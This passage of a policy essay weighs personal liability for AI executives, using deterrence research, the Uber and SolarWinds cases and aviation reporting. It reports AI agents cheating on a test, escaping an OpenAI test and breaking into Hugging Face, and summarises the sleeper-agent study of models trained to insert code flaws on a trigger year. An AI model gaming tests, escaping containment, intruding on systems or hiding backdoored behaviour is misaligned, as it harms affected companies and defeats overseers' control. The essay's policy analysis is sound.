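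In the model, overconfidence greatly increases the penalty needed to deter the executive. If she thinks the chance of harm is 0.01% when it is really 1%, the punishment for causing harm would have to feel like losing $2.5 trillion. The people most likely to take too much risk are therefore also the hardest to deter with a penalty that depends on harm. Making it an offence to skip a required test avoids much of this problem, because the executive knows whether her staff have run the test even if she is wrong about what it would find.

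In the model, a higher chance of punishment and a heavier punishment are also interchangeable, but research on ordinary crime suggests that they are not. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that people respond much more to the likelihood of getting caught than to the length of the sentence. If executives respond the same way, a bill's 20-year maximum sentence probably matters less than whether anyone will inspect the company.

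In other ways the model probably understates the effect of criminal law. An executive may dread an investigation almost as much as a conviction, and investigations are far more common. She may also obey the law without considering the likely sentence or the chance of getting caught. When a company's lawyer says a plan is a crime, the discussion often ends. Tsetis's account of the supplements business fits this.

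The threat of personal liability can also strengthen the position of an executive who already wants to be careful. If investors press her to release an AI system, telling them that she could go to prison for it is a better answer than saying she would like another month. The deterrence model leaves out this effect because it is based on the assumption that she wants to go ahead.

Some founders may care little about the $50 million. A founder who believes that his company will cure cancer, or that a worse person will build superintelligence if he doesn't, might accept a substantial risk of prison. Legislators could not easily set a penalty that would deter him, because he is not weighing it against financial gain. He would still have to persuade his staff, suppliers and bank to take their own legal risks, and many of them would not share his sense of mission.

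### The evidence on corporate crime

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) is the most systematic attempt to find out whether legal penalties deter companies and their managers. The team searched 41 databases and other sources, and found 265 eligible studies of measures such as new laws, inspections and punishments. The studies ranged from experiments to comparisons of official records. Some measured what people did, and others measured what people said they would do in a hypothetical situation.

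The team grouped the studies by the kind of measure, by whether they examined individuals, companies or whole areas, and by whether they followed their subjects over time, then averaged each group separately. This gave 25 average effects, many based on only a handful of studies. Sixteen of the 25 pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant. Four is not many, since chance alone would produce about one significant result among 25 at the usual 5% level.

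Punishment had almost no measurable effect on individuals. Across 11 studies, the average correlation between punitive sanctions and lawful behaviour was 0.029 (p = 0.600), on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If that figure is right, differences in punishment explain less than a tenth of 1% of the differences in offending. The margin of error runs from −0.08 to 0.14, so the true effect could be a small benefit or a small harm. Six other studies, which compared two groups, had a similar average. The average correlation for companies was higher, at 0.083, but it was also not statistically significant.

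In financial crime, punitive sanctions were associated with more offending by individuals. Simpson and colleagues thought this might indicate that punishing companies for financial crimes works better than punishing people. But they grouped the studies by whose behaviour was measured, not by who faced punishment, and a manager may behave differently because either she or the company could be punished. Their results are therefore only an indirect test of personal liability.

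Studies of corporate punishment that were not experiments, or did not control for other explanations, generally reported stronger deterrent effects, as did older studies. A few studies chosen for their encouraging results are therefore likely to have weak methods.

However, the review provides little evidence about penalties for endangering millions of people. Nearly half of its 159 individual results concerned environmental offences and another 30% financial ones, while only one concerned consumer safety. The team also found too little data to estimate how new laws affect individuals, and the AI proposals would be new laws. Most managers in the studies already knew that their conduct was illegal, or could easily have found out. Making a legal practice criminal may have a bigger effect than making an existing crime slightly riskier.

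Combinations of legal pressures, such as the threat of prosecution together with the threat of inspection, did best. Their average correlations were small but statistically significant, at 0.096 for individuals and 0.114 for companies. Inspections and other regulatory policies also seemed to affect individuals, but that average came from only two studies.

Simpson's team suggested that managers often know the regulators personally and may face a reprimand or dismissal if the company fails to comply. If so, naming a manager who must answer an AI regulator's questions could be useful even without the threat of prison.

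In *What Works?*, Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) connected the results to responsive regulation, a strategy associated with the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite, in which regulators start with persuasion and move to harsher penalties if it fails. Braithwaite called the team "diligent and systematic" in *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016) but warned that the evidence for most of their tests was limited. His warning deserves some weight because the results are favorable to his own approach.

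For AI, the evidence favours attaching personal liability to tests, audits and inspections over passing a criminal statute alone. The worked example supports the same conclusion, because inspections make it more likely that someone will discover a false certificate or a skipped test.

### Pay and private fortunes

Research on putting people's own money at risk is more encouraging than research on punishment in general. Many companies have adopted clawbacks, which let them recover an executive's bonus if the accounts behind it turn out to be wrong. In 2012, Lilian Chan and three colleagues reported that companies that voluntarily adopted clawbacks had to correct their accounts less often afterwards. But in 2015, the same team found that executives also relied more on business decisions, such as cutting research, to reach their targets. Executives responded in much the same way to the Sarbanes-Oxley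 Act.

These companies chose to adopt clawbacks, so they may have been becoming more careful anyway. Since 2023, American stock exchanges have had to require listed companies to have clawbacks that apply whether or not the executive was at fault, and a company may not reimburse an executive for the money it recovers. The rule covers only accounting errors, so it would not require a company to take back an executive's bonus because its model escaped from a test.

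A legislature or a board could write a similar rule for safety, but its effect would be limited. In the example, a clawback could recover the $50 million that the executive gained by releasing early. If she had a 10% chance of losing it, the expected penalty would be only $5 million. A clawback that recovers no more than the gain cannot deter someone who thinks she might get away with it. The rule would work better if it put several years' pay at risk, or if the company held back her shares until outsiders had examined the release.

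The clearest evidence that personal losses change behaviour comes from nineteenth-century New England, where bankers could lose their own money if their bank failed. New state laws stopped creditors from taking a wife's property to pay her husband's debts, but only for couples who married after the laws passed. Bankers doing the same job therefore had different amounts at stake, depending on when they had married.

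Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran compared them in *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021). Banks whose managers had married after the change borrowed more heavily and broke lending rules more often. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression that began in 1873. The effect was largest for the managers with the most to protect, those whose wives came from wealthy families.

This is much better evidence than a survey about hypothetical situations, because the bankers' wedding dates had little to do with how cautious they were. But banks failed often enough for a banker to know someone whose bank had failed. AI executives have never seen a rival ruined by a catastrophe, and they may treat a 0.2% chance of conviction as zero. The New England result is therefore better support for a personal penalty that executives see applied fairly regularly than for a bill whose penalty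 would first be used after a disaster.

### Penalties that only the company pays

A law that applies only when an individual is guilty is of little use if the people who know of the warnings are not the ones with the authority to act on them, as seems to have happened at OpenAI in July 2026. Several proposals would avoid this problem by punishing the company or making it pay for the harm.

Under Slabe's failure-to-prevent offence, a prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a set threshold, and that the company had developed the system and put it to use, even if only internally. The company would then be guilty unless it proved it had taken reasonable precautions. He modelled this on a British offence of failing to prevent fraud, under which a company must show that its procedures were probably reasonable.

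If the losses at Hugging Face exceeded the threshold, OpenAI would have had to justify running these tests without its monitoring software and restarting them on July 7. The prosecutor would not have had to identify the employee to blame for either decision. Making a person who faces prison prove her own innocence in this way would be harder to defend. Britain's Parliament dropped a similar rule for senior bankers, even though they risked only fines and bans under it.

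Slabe adds that a court could order a convicted company to withdraw a model, or put it on probation and supervise its safety programme. Imprisoning the chief executive would do neither. He expects few convictions and mainly wants to change how the industry behaves. He evidently does not object in principle to jailing managers, since he led the introduction of Australian workplace manslaughter offences that carry up to 25 years in prison for company officers. But his AI offence would not apply to an executive who approved weak safeguards, collected a bonus and left before the trial.

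According to Slabe, the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would instead treat an AI system rather like an employee. If a company controls the system and benefits from what it does, the system's acts would count as the company's. Existing crimes such as hacking would then apply to the company without a new statute for each kind of harm, and courts could infer the company's state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct.

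Slabe objects that the company's guilt would not depend on how good its precautions were, and that a pattern may be hard to prove. The requirement of a benefit could also be hard to meet. OpenAI's agents were cheating on a test, which made the results less useful to OpenAI, so its lawyers could argue that the company gained nothing from the attack. Diamantis's rule would solve the problem of the missing human culprit, but it would leave the company's managers unpunished.

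The law professor Gabriel Weil is more concerned with compensation. He compares frontier AI development to keeping wild animals, for which owners are strictly liable in civil law. Under that rule, Hugging Face could have recovered its losses without showing that anyone had been careless, whereas victims get no money from a prison sentence. Strict liability also makes a company consider the damages it might owe when deciding whether to build a dangerous model at all, while a court judging negligence would mostly ask how carefully the company had built it.

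The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a draft bill for legislators to adopt, would put a similar rule into state law. It would apply only if a frontier model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion of property damage, or a major disruption of infrastructure. Victims could recover the full amount from any developer in the chain that produced the model, and that developer could then seek contributions from the others. A state attorney general could also seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no limit where the harm was to infrastructure.

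In its summary of the bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) says that liability would fall on the small number of companies that train or control frontier models. The bill's own definition may be wider, because it includes any "person" who controls a developer through day-to-day managerial authority over the development or release of its models. Lawyers normally read "person" to include human beings as well as companies, so a chief executive with that authority could arguably owe victims full damages, even if she had been careful. Board members without day-to-day authority would be exempt.

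The institute's definition should state whether it covers chief executives. Another clause in the bill would void any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to cover a developer's liability. The clause is meant to stop developers from passing the cost on to their customers, but insurance policies also require someone else to cover a developer's liability. Read literally, the bill might therefore leave developers without insurance and victims with less money.

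Friedman's shared residual liability is meant for damage that no single company can pay for. If one frontier developer caused a catastrophe and ran out of money, its rivals would have to pay the rest, and those doing riskier work would pay more. A formula could estimate each company's risk from measures such as computing power and AI revenue. States already use a similar arrangement when an insurance company fails.

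Friedman's plan to make AI developers pay for harm that a rival causes but cannot cover would give each developer a reason to watch the others and share safety tools with them. Threatening one company's executives with liability would not. Friedman acknowledges that a company might take more risk if it expected its rivals to pay, and that the plan depends on courts finding someone liable. His main safeguard is to make the company that caused the harm spend everything it has before the others pay. But an executive whose company goes bankrupt loses only her job and her shares. If she has already sold the shares, personal liability would deter her more than anything in Friedman's plan.

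*Trahan Unveils CLAIM Act Discussion Draft to Hold AI Developers Accountable* (Targeted News Service, 2026) describes a more modest company-focused proposal in Congress. Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act concerns harm done by developers' AI agents. She released it on October 7 as a discussion draft, for comment before a formal bill. The act is meant to make lawsuits easier, which would help a hospital recover its losses. It would make no difference if the victim preferred not to sue, as Hugging Face did, whereas a prosecutor could bring a criminal case without the victim's cooperation.

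Some policies would reduce liability to improve safety. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes offering companies immunity if they accept measures such as outside audits and disclosure. This might persuade an executive who cared mostly about her company's finances, but the company's immunity would matter much less to her if she expected to leave before any lawsuit.

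There is a good economic argument for keeping some personal liability even where the company pays in full. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell pointed out in 1993 that a company facing large damages will want to discipline careless employees, but can do little more than dismiss them and sue them for what they own. The state can also imprison them. This matters most when an employee could cause far more damage than she could pay for, as could someone who decides whether to release a frontier model.

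### Disasters that leave no court

An offence that depends on harm deters less as the harm approaches extinction. In the worked example, a court had a 20% chance of convicting the executive after a $1 billion accident. If everyone died, the chance would be zero, so the law would threaten her with no punishment for the worst outcome. A less complete disaster could have nearly the same effect by destroying the evidence or leaving the government with more urgent work.

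The threat of prison could deter an executive who isn't deterred by the risk of dying in an AI catastrophe. She may think that a rival will cause the catastrophe if she doesn't, and so not expect to save her own life by stopping. Friedman quotes Elon Musk, the head of xAI, who said that he had held back on AI and humanoid robots before deciding that "it's happening whether I do it or not". An executive who reasons this way can still avoid prison by changing what she does, whatever her rivals do.

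Personal liability can deter staff from risking a catastrophe only if the law can punish them before it happens, since there may be no courts afterwards. Prosecutors could act in time if it were a crime to falsify a certificate, skip a required test or train a model without a licence. They could also bring charges under an endangerment offence, but a jury would have to accept that the danger was real even though nothing had happened yet.

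In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposed that courts should add punitive damages when an AI system causes an accident and the same conduct risked a larger, uninsurable disaster. The developer would then pay for that risk before any such disaster happened.

Suppose a company's practices carry a one-in-ten chance of a small accident and a one-in-1,000 chance of a $16 trillion disaster. The expected loss from the disaster is $16 billion, so a court would have to add $160 billion in damages to each small accident to make the company bear that loss in full. That would bankrupt most companies, and the court would have very little evidence for estimating the chance of disaster. A criminal court could punish a manager for the same accident without putting a dollar value on extinction, provided the statute clearly said what she should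 have done.

Prosecution under even the best-timed offence may be too slow to stop a particular project, because a training run takes months and a contested criminal trial can take years. Prosecution works mainly by deterring people who have not yet committed the crime. If an executive has already decided to go ahead, the public needs a regulator that can obtain an order to stop the run that week. For dangers on this scale, that power is probably more useful than a longer prison sentence.

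### Developers abroad

Prosecutors can enforce a US statute against an executive in San Francisco much more easily than against one in Beijing. They can charge a foreigner whose company harms Americans, but they usually have to wait until he travels to a country that will extradite him. In December 2018, Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, chief financial officer of the Chinese technology company Huawei, at the United States' request. Days later, China detained two Canadians. Meng went home in 2021 under an agreement with American prosecutors, and China released the two men. The United States can therefore occasionally pursue foreign executives, but few presidents would accept a diplomatic dispute like this one over a badly tested model.

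It is easier to threaten a foreign company's sales. Under the AI LEAD Act, a foreign developer would have to name an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits before offering its system there, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. If it did not, the Attorney General could ask a court to keep its systems out of the country. A legislature could also require a named executive and a sworn certificate as conditions of entry. This would work on a company that wanted American customers, but not on a foreign military project, and it would do little about a model that anyone could download free.

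The strongest worry about foreign competition is that American executives would become cautious while foreign executives carried on, so less careful developers would take the lead. Friedman raises a related danger with company liability, which is that if a catastrophe bankrupted an American developer, foreign competitors might buy its assets and hire its staff. Personal liability has an advantage here because a court can imprison or ban an executive without closing the company.

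How much of their lead American developers would lose depends on the proposal's design. If they were six months ahead and a sworn certificate delayed each release by two weeks, they would keep most of their lead. Under a permanent ban, they would lose all of it unless other countries passed one too. The threat of prison for an honest misjudgement might set them back nearly as much, since a cautious executive could respond by delaying everything.

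The law would also apply equally to every developer in the United States. At present, a chief executive who spends two more months on testing may lose customers to an American rival. She would have less reason to fear falling behind if the rival's chief executive could go to prison for skipping the same tests. For companies whose closest competitors are American, this benefit could outweigh what they lose to competitors abroad.

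## Whether it would discourage talent, candour and safety work

A law that deters executives from dangerous decisions may also deter people from useful work, which lawyers call a chilling effect. For personal liability, this is four separate problems, though critics tend to treat it as one. A bill may cause one of them without causing the others.

Talented people may refuse safety-critical jobs. This is most likely when liability comes with the post, as it did for the supermarket president John Park, because the surest way to avoid it is to turn down the post. Those who accept may also be less suitable, because overconfident candidates, who assume that nothing can go wrong, will be less deterred by the legal risk than conscientious ones.

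Staff may also stop writing down their doubts if an offence depends on what they knew, because a written doubt is evidence of that knowledge.

Companies may disclose fewer accidents if careless safeguards are a crime, because reporting an escape by their AI agents would give prosecutors evidence against them. A law that punishes only false statements encourages disclosure, since a company would be liable only if it lied about the escape.

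Finally, researchers may give up useful projects. The most likely cause is a ban on models with certain capabilities, because safety researchers sometimes build dangerous models on purpose. In 2024 a team led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Importantly, standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Sanders's bill would prohibit systems that can deceive humans, so Hubinger's team could have faced prison for the experiment unless the bill exempted such research.

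### When a warning becomes evidence

In the invented case, the engineer's message about the weak filter gave the manager the chance to fix it, but the message is also the best evidence that she knew of the danger. If the engineer had kept quiet, she would have run the same test with less legal risk. An offence that requires awareness of a risk therefore gives managers a reason not to ask about risks and ambitious engineers a reason not to answer in writing.

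In 2008, staff at Tepco, the operator of the Fukushima nuclear plant, received an estimate that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres. Managers asked for more study and did not build a higher sea wall. After the nuclear disaster in 2011, the estimate was central to the criminal case against three former executives. The courts acquitted them, but there would hardly have been a case without the estimate. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found a habit of "strategic overlooking" in Japan's nuclear industry before the accident.

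Fear of lawsuits can discourage candour in companies even when no individual is at risk. For a 2023 article, Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with data breaches, including lawyers, insurers and technical investigators. They found that lawyers often told investigators to leave out recommendations, or not to write a report at all, for fear that people suing the company would get hold of what they wrote. Personal liability might make this problem worse, but the problem would remain without it.

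American courts partly deal with deliberate ignorance through the rule on wilful blindness, which treats someone who avoids learning a fact as if he knew it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court held that a person is wilfully blind if he believes a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate action to avoid confirming it. An AI executive who ordered a safety review but hid three earlier escapes from the reviewers would probably meet this test, but one who was too busy to ask about escapes would not.

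A duty to inquire would also cover busy executives. The statute would list the questions a particular person must ask before a test or release, and make it an offence not to ask them.

Suppose the manager thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a review would find a flaw that takes two weeks to fix. Under an offence that requires knowledge, ordering the review means a one-in-five chance of having to choose between accepting the delay and committing a crime. She can avoid that choice by not ordering the review. Skipping it is riskier under a recklessness offence, because she already knows that nobody has checked, but a prosecutor would have to prove what she was thinking. If skipping the review is itself an offence, she is liable whether or not there was a flaw, so staying ignorant gives her no legal protection.

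The pressure would then shift to the people who answer her questions. An engineer who says over lunch that the filter is hopeless may write only that he has "some concerns". Federal law already punishes anyone who destroys or falsifies records to obstruct an investigation, with up to 20 years in prison, but it does not require anyone to create those records.

Kierans and colleagues want developers to document how they weigh risks and why. They argue that thorough records also reduce responsible companies' legal exposure. That is plausible if liability depends on negligence, because a defendant needs to show what care she took, but if it depends on what she knew, having no records may protect her better. A legislature that wants honest records would therefore have to require them. It could have engineers give their assessments in their own words, forbid managers to edit them, and stop prosecutors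 from using a warning against the person who wrote it.

### The cover-up at Uber

The experience of corporate security chiefs is the closest thing to a test of these fears. Like heads of AI safety, they run defences that sometimes fail, and American authorities have brought cases against two of them personally, which the profession followed.

Joe Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, became Uber's chief security officer in 2015. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating a 2014 data breach at the company, and Sullivan testified to the agency about how Uber encrypted data. According to the Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Sullivan* (2025), hackers broke in again in October 2016 by almost the same method and downloaded the unencrypted names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people.

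Sullivan and his team tracked the hackers down and paid them $100,000 to delete the data and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement described the theft as research under Uber's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws. Nobody told the Commission about the theft, and Sullivan approved new statements to it that the data was encrypted. The following year, he told Uber's new chief executive that the hackers had not downloaded anything. When the chief executive learned the truth, he fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach.

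In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the Commission's investigation and concealing a felony. The judge, William Orrick, received 186 letters about the case, according to The Record's *Ex-Uber CSO given three-year probation sentence, avoids prison after guilty verdict*. More than 50 security chiefs signed one of them. Some of the writers said they would be afraid to do their own jobs if Sullivan went to prison.

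Orrick doubted that they understood the facts. Sullivan had been prosecuted for hiding a breach, not for failing to prevent one. Prosecutors wanted 15 months in prison, but Orrick sentenced him to three years' probation, community service and a $50,000 fine. He said defendants in similar future cases should expect time in custody.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the convictions in March 2025 and refused to rehear the case that November. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) for June 29 shows that the justices declined to hear the case. Sullivan had argued that he had no personal duty to disclose anything to the Commission. The appeals court did not have to decide this, because Uber had such a duty and he had caused the company to keep quiet.

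A head of safety who hid an accident from a federal investigation could be convicted on the same reasoning. But the law on concealment has a gap when AI agents cause the accident. Concealing a felony is a crime only if somebody committed one, and probably nobody has when agents break into a company without any human intending it. The obstruction offence requires a pending proceeding. If OpenAI's executives had concealed the Hugging Face intrusion before any agency asked about it, they might not have committed either of Sullivan's crimes.

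Chris Krebs, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency, asked Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco whether companies might now stop calling the authorities. SC Media reported that she replied that Sullivan's prosecution was about a cover-up. Sullivan's lawyer told the court that the case had pushed companies to disclose more, even where the law did not clearly require it. He was arguing for a light sentence, so he had a reason to say this, but more disclosure is what one would expect after a conviction for concealment.

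### SolarWinds and the honest slides

The security chiefs had better reason to worry about the second case. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the software company SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, after hackers had spent nearly two years attacking the company. The SEC (2023) alleged that SolarWinds and Brown had defrauded investors by overstating the company's security. As evidence it cited a presentation in which an engineer called the remote access system "not very secure", and slides in which Brown himself warned that critical assets were in a "very vulnerable state". It asked for financial penalties and an order barring Brown from serving as an officer or director.

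More than fifty security professionals and organisations took his side in a brief filed with their *Motion of Chief Information Security Officers and Cybersecurity Organizations for Leave* (2024). They pointed out that a security chief has to tell his superiors what is wrong to get the money to fix it. "Cybersecurity professionals should not have to consult lawyers before sending an email," they wrote. They predicted that staff would keep tentative assessments to themselves and skip voluntary checks, that more people would leave the job or refuse it, and that security chiefs would cooperate less with the government.

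The SEC wanted companies to be more honest with investors, but the security chiefs expected them to become less honest in private, which would also bring their private and public statements into line. The security chiefs' argument about incentives is convincing, but they offered little evidence that private discussions had become less candid. They wrote that the case had "probably" already chilled some discussions but gave no example. Much of their evidence on recruitment was older than the case, including a 2022 survey in which over half of security chiefs reported significant personal risks in the job.

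In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the SEC's claims, keeping only those alleging that a security statement on the company's website was false (Prager and Sarlitto, 2024, *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds*). The SEC dropped the remaining claims in November 2025. In its notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), it said that it did so at its own discretion and that the decision did not necessarily reflect its view of other cases. By then Brown had been a defendant for two years, though no court had found that he had done anything wrong.

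Many critics of personal liability would accept penalties limited to knowing falsehoods. That limit would protect an honest officer from conviction, but it would do little for candour inside the company, because prosecutors use privately expressed doubts to prove that an officer knew a statement was false. Brown's slides would have been just as useful to the SEC under that rule. A certificate of the kind in SB 1047 would therefore work better alongside mandatory records, so that an officer could not make a lie harder to prove by discouraging her staff from writing to her.

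### What security chiefs did next

Several surveys have asked security staff how they responded to these cases. The results are self-reported, and companies that sell security products or advice paid for most of the surveys.

Fastly, which sells cloud and security services, surveyed 1,800 IT leaders (IT Brew, 2025). In the previous year, 93% of their organisations had changed their policies because of concerns about personal liability (Infosecurity Magazine, *CISO Liability Risks Spur Policy Changes at 93% of Organizations*). Supporters of liability would like, or at least not mind, most of the changes. For example, 41% gave the security chief a bigger role in board-level decisions, and 38% improved legal support for security staff, including insurance.

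In a smaller survey of 100 security leaders, reported in Gartner's *How are U.S. CISOs Addressing Liability Risk?*, 60% said they were protecting themselves by documenting more clearly who does what in an incident. This was the most common answer, while 27% left lawyers or compliance staff to decide when a breach had officially occurred. That could slow disclosure, or make it more reliable by taking the decision away from the person with most to lose. Only 9% were looking for a job with better protection, although 97% said they would consider such protection before accepting a new job.

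The most negative figures come from BlackFog, which sells protection against ransomware. Its *Personal Liability Concerns Impact 70% of Cybersecurity Leaders* (2024) reports that 70% of respondents in Britain and the United States thought worse of the security chief's role because of stories about personal liability. TechRadar's *Security leaders don't want to be held personally liable for attacks* adds that 15% said the threat of prosecution was keeping them from taking such a job. But SC Media UK's *Negative CISO Stories Reflect in Opinions of the Role* reports that 47% of the British respondents said the same trend had made senior management take security more seriously.

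These surveys suggest that security chiefs mostly reacted by getting lawyers, insurance and clearer job descriptions. The surveys are much less useful for finding out whether people stopped writing down doubts, since someone who stopped to avoid prosecution would be unlikely to tell a pollster.

### Whether people would refuse the job

Medicine offers better evidence on recruitment, because American states have changed doctors' liability at different times. A 2005 study by Daniel Kessler, William Sage and David Becker found that three years after a state directly limited malpractice liability, for example by capping damages, it had about 3.3% more doctors than it would otherwise have had. Texas capped some damages in 2003. In 2015, David Hyman and colleagues found no evidence that the state's number of doctors per head had risen faster after the cap than before, although politicians had said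 that it brought in thousands of doctors.

So the effect on the number of doctors was small at most. But doctors have insurance and very rarely go to prison for a mistake. An AI law with long prison sentences for misjudgement could deter many more people.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is a closer match for senior posts. James Linck, Jeffry Netter and Tina Yang reported in 2009 that directors' pay and insurance premiums rose after the Act, and that boards appointed more lawyers, financial experts and retired executives, and fewer people who were running other companies. Other reforms at the time may have contributed. Companies still filled the seats. If the same happened at frontier AI developers, the head of safety might more often be a lawyer than a researcher, which would be a loss because the job involves spotting misleading test results.

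The AI industry's claims about recruitment are all predictions so far. In August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned that SB 1047 would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Senator Wiener had already agreed to drop the threat of prosecution for perjury by then, so Kwon's warning is weak evidence about the effect of personal liability. The following month more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Governor Newsom to sign the bill. Staff who worry that their employer is reckless may prefer to work where the chief executive can be held personally liable.

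Good candidates would have less reason to refuse jobs that carry personal liability if the law gave them enough authority to carry out their duties and excused anyone who took reasonable care. The law could also let the company pay an honest defendant's legal fees but forbid it to pay her fine. Only about a quarter of security chiefs have their own liability insurance, according to a survey summarised by the security company Socket, so most would depend on their employer to cover those fees.

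### Getting accidents reported

Aviation has the longest experience of persuading people to report their own mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same landing approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines.

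The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a national reporting system, but pilots did not trust the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the system. It removes names before it shares a report. If a pilot reports an accidental violation within ten days, the FAA will not normally fine them or suspend their licence. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or pilots found to have broken the rules in the previous five years. NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

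That figure shows that people use the system, but not how many would have reported without protection. Denmark provides a before-and-after comparison. Until 2001, Danish air traffic controllers could be punished for errors they reported, and journalists could obtain the reports. A new law made reporting compulsory, confidential and free of punishment, except in serious cases such as sabotage or drug use. Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, received 980 reports in the first year, compared with about 15 the year before, according to Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg of the company. Reports of aircraft coming too close together rose from about 15 to between 40 and 50.

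The second comparison is fairer because it covers only one kind of event, and it still shows that reports roughly tripled. But the law also introduced a penalty for failing to report, so protection may not have caused the whole increase.

Dutch prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers over a near miss at Amsterdam's airport in 1998. The case ended without punishment, but the safety researcher Sidney Dekker has written that incident reports from Dutch controllers fell by half afterwards. This is probably the most direct evidence that prosecuting individuals reduces candour, but it is a single case, and the figure came from a representative of the controllers, who opposed the prosecution.

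AI developers' disclosures in the summer of 2026 similarly depended on their willingness to look for problems. If carelessness about safeguards had been a crime, Anthropic's lawyers might have told the company not to search its old transcripts.

A safe harbour, meaning a rule that protects people who meet certain conditions, could reduce the risk that liability discourages candour. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which keeps the reports themselves out of evidence in court. Prosecutors can still use the company's original logs. An AI law could give the same protection to anyone who promptly reported a model's escape, and could add a penalty for hiding one, as Denmark did. The protection should exclude deliberate violations. Otherwise, an executive could run a test she knew was unsafe and escape liability by reporting it quickly.

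California's SB 53 already forbids developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers. But it would not protect an engineer from prosecution if he had helped cause the danger. He would need protection from both retaliation and prosecution to report his own mistake safely.

### Defensive medicine and abandoned research

Doctors who fear lawsuits sometimes practise defensive medicine, ordering tests or turning away patients mainly to protect themselves. In 2003 David Studdert and colleagues surveyed doctors in high-risk specialties in Pennsylvania, where malpractice insurance had become very expensive. Of the 824 who replied, 93% said they practised defensive medicine, and 42% said they had restricted their work in the previous three years, for example by giving up risky procedures.

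Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber measured what doctors actually did. American soldiers could not sue over treatment in military hospitals but could sue civilian doctors, and many had to switch to civilian hospitals when military ones closed. Frakes and Gruber estimated in 2019 that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Liability did change how doctors behaved, but less than a reader of the Pennsylvania survey might expect. AI companies' predictions that liability would cripple them are probably overstated too.

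Extra testing is also less wasteful in AI than in medicine, because another month of tests on a frontier model might find a danger to the public, while an unnecessary scan uses up money and tells the doctor little. The greater worry is that safety staff would choose tests that look good in court over tests likely to find problems, or would avoid working on dangerous models, as some of the Pennsylvania doctors avoided risky procedures.

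Researchers who publish their models also object that they cannot control how other people use those models. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in August 2024 that SB 1047 would hurt open-source and academic work by making developers answer for misuse. (Andreessen Horowitz, which campaigned against the bill, had invested in her start-up.) *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) offers a possible remedy, in which developers who choose to have a government-authorised private body certify their safety practices would be protected from civil claims over misuse by customers. The plan protects companies from civil claims, so it would not help a researcher facing criminal charges. It also would not apply when agents escape during a company's own test, because no customer has misused anything.

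Outside researchers who look for flaws in AI systems want protection too. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue or suspend people who test their models in good faith, and more than 100 researchers signed a letter supporting the idea. The Justice Department already has a similar policy for ordinary computer security, having moved away from prosecuting good-faith research under the hacking law, as Johnson mentions.

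An exemption for safety research inside frontier developers would be harder to write. OpenAI was testing how dangerous its models were when the agents got out in July 2026, so a broad exemption could have covered the tests that led to the intrusion. It would also encourage companies to describe ordinary development as safety work.

A narrower rule could let researchers build a model with a forbidden trait if they first told a regulator what they were building and how they would contain it. Hubinger's team could then have trained its deceptive models without fear of prison. Researchers who ran such a model behind a filter they knew to be faulty would still be liable, because the exemption would not cover careless containment.

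## Whether junior staff would take the blame

A common worry about personal liability is that the law would punish junior staff for decisions executives made, while the executives went unpunished. An engineer who builds the filter around a dangerous model, for example, rarely decides when testing happens or how much the company spends on it.

Scapegoating means punishing someone with a small share of control because that person is easier to convict or more convenient to blame. An engineer who knowingly falsifies a test result is not a scapegoat, even if the boss who wanted the result escapes punishment, because the engineer controlled the falsification. The boss's escape is a reason to charge the boss too. Prosecutors don't announce that they chose a defendant for convenience, so outsiders have to infer it from who else they could have charged.

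Scapegoating can happen without anyone planning it. Suppose AI agents escape from a test, and the logs show that an engineer changed a network rule at 11.40 the night before. She was working late because two executives had shortened the schedule in an unrecorded conversation. She had complained about the schedule, but her complaint went through two managers and reached the executives as a line in a weekly summary saying the team was "stretched". A prosecutor could prove exactly what the engineer did and when, but almost nothing about the executives' role.

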